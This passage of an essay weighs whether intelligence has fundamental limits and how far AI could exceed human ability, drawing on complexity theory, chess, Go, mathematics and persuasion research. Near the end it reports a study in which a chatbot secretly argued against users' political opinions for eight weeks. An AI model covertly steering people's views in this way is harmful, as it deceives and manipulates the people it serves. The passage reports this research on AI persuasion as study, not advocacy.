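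### Whether intelligence is too vague for a theorem

The claim can also rest on the vagueness of the word "intelligence". Adams complains in his Pebblebed essay that mathematics has no solid concept of intelligence, which could support this reading. Chollet reviews a century of attempts to define and measure intelligence and sees two conceptions behind them, one of a collection of skills at particular tasks and the other of a general ability to learn. A theorem about one might not apply to the other.

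The argument runs as follows:

1. A theorem can limit something only if that thing has an exact definition.
2. Computability and complexity theorists define their terms exactly, but researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.
3. So a theorem can limit only what some particular author means by intelligence.
4. So no theorem limits intelligence itself.

The first step is wrong, because a theorem can cover many definitions of intelligence at once. Christiano's argument that some program must be the best for a fixed amount of computing, for example, works for any way of scoring programs. Other results cover only some definitions. The halting problem rules out perfect intelligence if that requires a correct answer to every halting question, but not if it requires answers only to the questions that people are likely to ask.

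Someone who says the word "intelligence" is too vague for any bound to apply can't also be confident that intelligence could grow forever.

A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* considers it silly to deny that an AI is intelligent just because it would be helpless in a universe of pure randomness. That is reasonable, since people would be helpless there too. But someone defending the claim that the limits bind data handling and not intelligence could blame every failure on data handling. Nothing could then count as a limit on intelligence, so the claim would be true only by definition.

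In ordinary use, "data handling" and "intelligence" overlap. A brilliant mathematician may be poor at mental arithmetic, which is a failure to handle data but doesn't seem to matter much for intelligence. Someone who forgets the start of every sentence before reaching the end also fails to handle data, and would have trouble showing intelligence of any kind.

### A perfect chess player

No computability limit applies to ordinary chess, because it has finitely many positions. Nobody has proved how much work perfect play requires. A machine could in principle play perfectly by looking up each position in an enormous table. Such tables already exist for more than 400 trillion positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting kings and pawns. Looking up a move takes no insight, yet even the most intelligent opponent could never do better against a complete table than the position allows. The rules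 of chess set this ceiling, and it applies to intelligence as much as to data handling.

A player without the table has to choose which moves to examine. If each position has 35 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both sides leads to $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. But once you find a reply that refutes a move, you don't need to look at the other replies to it. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that a player who always happens to examine the best move first needs only $2 \times 35^3 - 1 = 85{,}749$ of those positions to be sure of the best result.

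That is about 21,000 times less work for the same answer. Yampolskiy suggested that better answers to certain hard problems would come from more hardware rather than more intelligence, but here a better order of search gives the same speedup as a computer 21,000 times as fast. However, 85,749 is the proven minimum number of final positions to examine if those positions could have any values. To examine fewer, the player has to know more about chess, such as which endings are always drawn, or accept some risk of error.

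### A scientist choosing a hypothesis

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data, which we can take to be the shortest program that outputs the data. No program can find that shortest program for every data set. The proof is like Legg's about powerful predictors. If such a program existed, a short program could use it to find and print a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

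A more intelligent scientist could still find a shorter program that produces the data than anyone else has found, and others could check it by running it. For example, ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the first million decimal digits of pi, so it can't shrink a file of them much below 415,000 bytes. Someone who recognises the digits can replace the file with a program of less than 1,000 bytes.

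There may be many chances to find shorter summaries of real data. Wolfram writes in Wolfram Science that human perception is far from adequate for finding minimal summaries of data in almost every case with significant complexity. A better mind could find some of the summaries we miss without contradicting the theorem, which implies only that the scientist has no general method for determining whether a shorter one exists.

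### A scheduler that accepts a good plan

Suppose a workshop has two identical machines, two three-hour jobs and three two-hour jobs. A simple rule is to start the longest jobs first and give each new job to whichever machine is free sooner. Under this rule, each machine gets a three-hour job and then a two-hour job, and one also gets the last two-hour job, so the work takes seven hours. The best plan puts both three-hour jobs on one machine and the rest on the other, and takes six hours.

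With five jobs, anyone can find the best plan by trying every plan. When the number of jobs can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program always finds the best plan. But Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that, with two machines, the simple rule's plan never takes more than 7/6 as long as the best one, so the example above is the worst case. In 1987 Dorit Hochbaum and David Shmoys published a polynomial-time method that guarantees a plan within any chosen percentage of the best, such as 1%, although smaller percentages take much longer.

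Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough plan "satisficing". An intelligent scheduler would also judge when to stop looking. If an extra hour matters little, it can accept the seven-hour plan and turn to something else. It might also notice that one of the jobs is unnecessary. But if a customer will pay only for the shortest possible plan, a good approximation is worth nothing, and the complexity limit applies in full.

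### A code-breaker who steals the key

Most codes in daily use rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, so no theorem rules out a fast way to break them. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that text encrypted with an older method, the one-time pad, reveals nothing about the message except its length. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

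If the coded message has five letters, exactly one key would turn any given five-letter word into that message, and all keys are equally likely, so "START" and "DELAY" fit equally well. A code-breaker with unlimited computing could list every possible message but couldn't tell which was right. The information needed to choose isn't in the coded text, so this is neither a computability limit nor a complexity limit.

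A more intelligent code-breaker could steal the key or look for mistakes in how people use it. In the Second World War, Soviet agencies used some of their key pages twice, which later let American code-breakers read parts of many messages. The same approach works against modern codes. Gwern says the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important things for a system's security.

These methods don't violate Shannon's theorem, because they give the code-breaker new information. They also require both intelligence and the ability to act. A system that can only work on the coded text can't steal a key. The computer scientist Dan Weld makes a similar point about risk in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He says Knight Capital's automated trading system was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, but it lost $440 million in 45 minutes because it could make trades,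 whereas AlphaGo can only play Go.

### What is left of the claim

The theorems apply to intelligence too, since everything an intelligent machine does is a computation. The claim is still partly right, because a limit on solving a whole class of problems doesn't by itself limit how well an agent can pursue its goals. The agent may meet only easy cases, accept an approximate answer or find another way to achieve its goals.

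The view that the limits bind data handling but not intelligence is easier to defend for computability limits than for complexity limits. A computability limit rules out only a method that is right in all of infinitely many cases, and no agent meets infinitely many cases. It is hard to think of a practical goal that an agent could reach only with a perfect method. Computability limits are also proved, so no later discovery will make them stricter or looser.

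Complexity limits apply to finite tasks and limit how much an agent can do with its time and hardware. If a task requires an exact answer and has no shortcut, even the most intelligent agent has to do all the work. This lowers the resource-bound ceiling under any definition of intelligence that counts results. But many of these limits depend on hardness assumptions, and after October 2026 it would be unwise to treat such an assumption as a permanent limit on what machines can do.

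How much a complexity limit matters also depends on who chooses the problem. A scheduler can often solve a slightly different problem instead, and an engineer can design a machine so that its faults are easy to find. Code-breakers have less freedom because their opponents choose the problem and try to make it hard.

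## How much room there is above human ability

A ceiling on intelligence matters in practice only if machines would soon reach it. If the ceiling lay just above the best human experts, AI would soon stop improving noticeably, but we could learn almost nothing from it about the coming decades if it lay far above them.

How much room there is above human ability also depends on which humans we compare machines with. A machine could outperform one person with a pencil much more easily than a well-equipped team of experts. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with an imaginary team of experts, and they expect it to work at least ten times as fast as the team. They allow the team only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because people who could use any technology they can invent could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer, so no machine would ever count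 as superhuman.

### Why people are probably not at the top

Chalmers (2010) doubted that human processing is "even close to the limits of what is physically possible". He considered several ways in which progress might stop at our level, and thought none of them very plausible. People might be as intelligent as any system can be. They might be at a local maximum, where any small change would make them less intelligent even though much more intelligent systems are possible. Or much greater intelligence might be possible, but our ability to create it might run out exactly at our own level.

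One reason to share his doubt is that brains had to meet many requirements unrelated to intelligence, such as being made of living cells, running on about 20 watts and fitting through a birth canal. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, says that expanding the birth canal is harder than the equivalent step for an AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the lowest level of intelligence that can build a technological civilisation, because they built one soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to.

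Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top of even what biology could produce. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and he finds it plausible that the series continues. But he can't rule out that we already achieve our goals almost as well as possible, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to suit the person's real goal. For example, a farmer might plant five poor crops instead of one good one because he mainly wants never to starve.

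Genewein and colleagues think AI probably won't level off near human intelligence, largely because computers can do things that brains can't. A language model can read several books in seconds. Its owner can give it more memory or move it to a faster machine. The owner can also copy it along with everything it has learned, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. The copies can then share what they learn directly with each other. These advantages grow as computers improve.

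Copying matters even if no single AI gets much smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of four each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, and $1 billion would then pay for about a million copies.

A million copies needn't be much more intelligent than one, though. Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. More workers help most when they can divide up a task, or when someone can easily recognise the best of many attempts. For example, a thousand mathematicians can try different approaches to a theorem and keep the one that works. More advisers may not help a president decide about a war if they disagree and no one can easily tell who is right.

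### What the fundamental limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how fast computers run, how much energy they need and how much information fits in a given space |
| Real time | How soon results arrive from experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough |
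| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how quickly |
| Missing knowledge | How well anyone can predict or control a system from incomplete data and imperfect measurements |
| Complexity | How fast anyone can solve large problems, especially in the worst case |
| Logic | What any program can compute, and what any system of axioms can prove |

Some of these limits rule out particular feats. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so no machine could get a probe there within a year of Earth time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* names only two feats that are almost surely beyond any machine, however intelligent: breaking the laws of physics and computing something that no Turing machine can. It also notes that prominent computer scientists used to say that no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat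 a top professional at Go.

We can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do most of the things people hope or fear it would do. Genewein and colleagues use "curing" ageing as an example. Trials would take time, and researchers would have to work with incomplete data, but neither fact implies a maximum human lifespan. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so nothing in physics or logic prevents a mammal from living that long. Whether anyone could make a human live that long is a biological question.

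Another of their examples is restoring the pre-industrial climate. The air now holds roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation. Separating that much from the air would take at least $5 \times 10^{20}$ joules, a little less energy than the world uses in a year. Real machines would need several times as much, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the amount in the air fell. Physics therefore sets a high minimum for the energy required, but it doesn't determine whether a much more capable civilisation could supply it.

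### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly (2017), a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". He observes that scientists know of no infinite physical quantity. Heat and speed are finite, and he says space and time are too, so he expects the same of reason.

Cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. More importantly, knowing that a scale has an upper limit gives no reason to think that we are near it, because the limit can be very far away. For example, physicists often take the Planck temperature, about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ kelvins, as the point beyond which temperature stops making sense in current theories. That is more than $10^{29}$ times as hot as a human body.

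Kelly's main argument is that intelligence has no single scale. He thinks minds differ along many dimensions, such as memory, deduction and spatial reasoning. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a horse by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many strange minds, each better than us in some ways and worse in others. He says no single AI will do everything better than we do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

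His observation about animals is correct, but it doesn't establish the last claim. A system that is better than another on every dimension is better overall, however we weight the dimensions. The usual definition of superintelligence requires less than that, only a large lead in nearly all cognitive tasks. Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general scale of intelligence either. It works if some particular ability, such as programming, helps create systems with more of that ability, and if other abilities we care about improve along with it.

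Kelly also cites an engineer's rule that you can't optimise everything at once, and concludes that a mind that does everything will do nothing especially well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument in 2017, drawing on a looser form of the no-free-lunch theorem. He imagined an organism that resists heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survives more than a tardigrade, and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He argued that such a creature couldn't evolve, because what helps in one environment hurts in another. He thought the same was true of brains, so no single network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan to take over the world.

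These trade-offs apply when resources and the level of engineering are fixed. A designer in 2000 had to choose between a good camera and a small phone, but a phone today takes better pictures than many dedicated cameras of that time. One reader replied to Hoel that people do better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks despite the no-free-lunch theorems. A general system can also use specialised ones, as when an AI runs a chess program to win at chess without becoming worse at poker.

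Hoel has since added a note to his essay accepting that single AI systems now do well across many tasks. He expects to see human-level general AI in his lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's essay unconvincing from the start and called it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

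### Whether returns flatten out

Intelligence could also keep growing by smaller and smaller amounts, as in Walsh's example of a system that improves forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. In 2025 Arle proposed an "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis". An asymptote is a level that a curve keeps getting closer to without crossing, and as with any ceiling, the important question is how high it is.

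Kelly asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computing and algorithms, so ability rises one level at a time. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. Even so, ability keeps rising as long as the inputs keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold each year. If each new level required ten times as much effective computing as the last, AI would gain a level a year until that growth slowed.

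There is some evidence that progress requires more research effort over time. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate as it had in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that if the number of AI researchers a fixed budget could run grew tenfold a year, it would grow 18-fold in little more than a year. They add that this comparison leaves out the experiments AI researchers would still have to run.

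Diminishing returns from more computing depend heavily on the kind of problem. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) grants that more computing greatly improves performance at proving theorems, writing code and playing chess, but argues that most decisions concern societies, markets, people or ecosystems, for which reliable data is limited. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but nobody has data on the passing moods and circumstances that lead a particular person to commit one, and further reasoning could not make up for that missing data.

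Heylighen is probably right that such problems have a lower ceiling than chess does, but he doesn't show that people have reached it. Hurricane forecasters already had decades of weather records when Google DeepMind's model used them to give an extra day of warning. Heylighen also says that AI gained its recent abilities by absorbing nearly all the knowledge people had written down, a step nobody can repeat. That is a reason to expect this source of progress to run out, and AI would then have to learn more from its own experiments.

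Alexander Lerchner has hypothesized that AI trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine our concepts but not discover new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier". They think it very improbable that a modern language model trained on as much text as today's, but all of it from before Isaac Newton, could have reasoned its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or calculus. If the barrier is real, a single AI might stay near human level in this respect, although large groups of AIs could still go beyond that level.

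The thought experiment sets a very high standard. Nearly everyone who lived before Newton also failed to discover gravitation, and it took more than two centuries to get from his theory to Einstein's. Go provides a partial counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself and found sequences of moves that professionals had never used and later adopted. However, Go has simple, fixed rules, so AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show that a machine could discover new concepts in physics the same way.

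### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people could understand anything a superintelligence could. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers". A computer that can run any program is universal in the sense that a more advanced one could be faster and have more memory but couldn't compute anything new. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way, so people differ from any possible mind only in speed and memory, and they can add both by using computers.

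Turing proved that one machine can imitate all others, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanations, partly because nobody has an exact definition of one. Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory would still limit what people can understand in practice. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages. Reading it at five pages a day would take over five years. At the same rate, a proof 1,000 times as long would take more than 5,000 years.

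Kelly makes the same point, although he doesn't believe in superhuman AI. He writes that all thinking is equivalent if you ignore time, but that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. People can also follow an explanation without understanding it. Someone could check that every line of a long proof follows from the lines before and still not know why the theorem is true.

Deutsch could answer that people will keep up by enlarging their own minds. Perhaps they will, but a person whose memory and speed had grown a millionfold would be a good example of how much room there is above today's human ability. His argument is therefore compatible with enormous headroom. He denies that there are truths human beings could never grasp, however much help they had.

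### What a plateau would tell us

If AI stopped improving, we would still have to find out why. Ord separates the limits of intelligence itself from those of the hardware, the algorithms and the system that began the process. They would look alike at first, but they would have different remedies:

| What has run out | Example | What could restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect tic-tac-toe player | Nothing |
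| Hardware | Chips can't use energy any more efficiently | A new kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The training method can't produce new concepts | A new training method |
| The starting system | Each AI passes the same flaw on to its successor | A fresh start from a different AI |

Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence. Developers could run short of training data, money or energy. Large neural networks might not be sufficient, research might get harder, and the abstraction barrier might be real. People may be unable to grade work better than their own, and governments might deliberately slow AI down. None of the seven is a limit on intelligence itself, so AI could stall near human level for years even if much greater intelligence is possible.

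Nor can we tell from fast growth that the top is far away. Ord notes that processes which start out exponential usually turn out to be the beginning of an S-curve. A simple equation for one is

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

where $A$ is the current level of capability, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $k$ is the initial growth rate and $K$ is the height of the plateau. Without the last term, growth would be exponential forever. The table shows how much of that exponential growth is left at different levels, for a plateau at 100 and one at 10,000.

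| Current level, $A$ | Growth left if the plateau is at 100 | Growth left if the plateau is at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 99.1% |

At level 1, a ceiling 100 times higher and a ceiling 10,000 times higher produce growth rates that differ by only 1%. Forecasters would have to know the growth rate more accurately than that to tell which ceiling applied. Current estimates are far less accurate, with published figures for how fast AI algorithms improve ranging from threefold to sixfold a year.

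People can also mistake a slowdown for a ceiling. Ord argues that growth faster than exponential would probably end once the time between generations of AI stopped shrinking. But if every generation took a month and doubled the capability of the last, capability would still grow exponentially, doubling every month.

### Chess and Go

Machines passed the best humans at board games long enough ago for us to see what came next. Chess programs kept improving after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2007 a program called Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won 5½ to 2½. More recent programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600 on lists of computer players, compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, although ratings from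 games between computers aren't strictly comparable with human ones.

Chess programs now seem close to a ceiling. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had DeepMind's AlphaZero play against itself, and about 88% of games were drawn at one second per move, compared with about 98% at one minute per move. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so this increase is what we would expect if longer thinking time was removing the last serious mistakes. Organisers of computer tournaments now start games from lopsided positions, because otherwise nearly all of them would be drawn.

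Go programs improved even faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. That version had a rating of 3,739 on DeepMind's scale, and AlphaGo Zero had reached 5,185 by October 2017. A gap of that size implies that the older program would win about one game in 4,000. People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years, many of them as a profession, and had still left a great deal undiscovered, so long and serious human effort is poor evidence that a ceiling is close.

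A program can be far better than people without being close to perfect, though. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program learned to build a kind of encircling group that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, studied the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. This is also a reason to be cautious about the draws in chess, since a program that plays itself may never punish the mistakes that both sides share.

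### Mathematics

No one knows where the ceiling is in mathematics, but it is clearly well above what people had achieved by 2025. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and eight times as many as in the best earlier year. Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of recent human ones.

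At least 32 of these 100 problems turned out to be solvable, although mathematicians had failed to solve them for years or decades and they could easily have seemed, from the outside, to be beyond any mind. The same thing happened with the hardness assumptions that were broken in October.

The kind of headroom is harder to identify. A machine might solve a problem because it has deeper ideas than any person, or because it can try thousands of ordinary ideas while a mathematician tries one. Either would put the machine ahead of us, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show how much headroom remains. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The others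 might need a better model, a second attempt or a proof too long for any computer, and some may have no proof.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is much closer to the messy, uncertain problems that Heylighen has in mind. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people at persuasion.

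So trained professionals had not reached the ceiling, even in a skill that people have practised for as long as they have had language. But by some measures, the ceiling can't be extremely far above them. If a canvasser gets a donation from one person in ten, even a perfect persuader can get only ten times as many people to give.

How much an AI persuades people also depends on the circumstances. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved them by 21 points.

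The small effect could mean that people are hard to influence without their noticing, or only that the subject seldom came up. Either way, one point isn't the limit of what AI can do, since open argument achieved far more. But the result is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could steer whole populations by quiet hints, because a machine can be far better than people at winning arguments and still have little effect on someone who isn't arguing with it.
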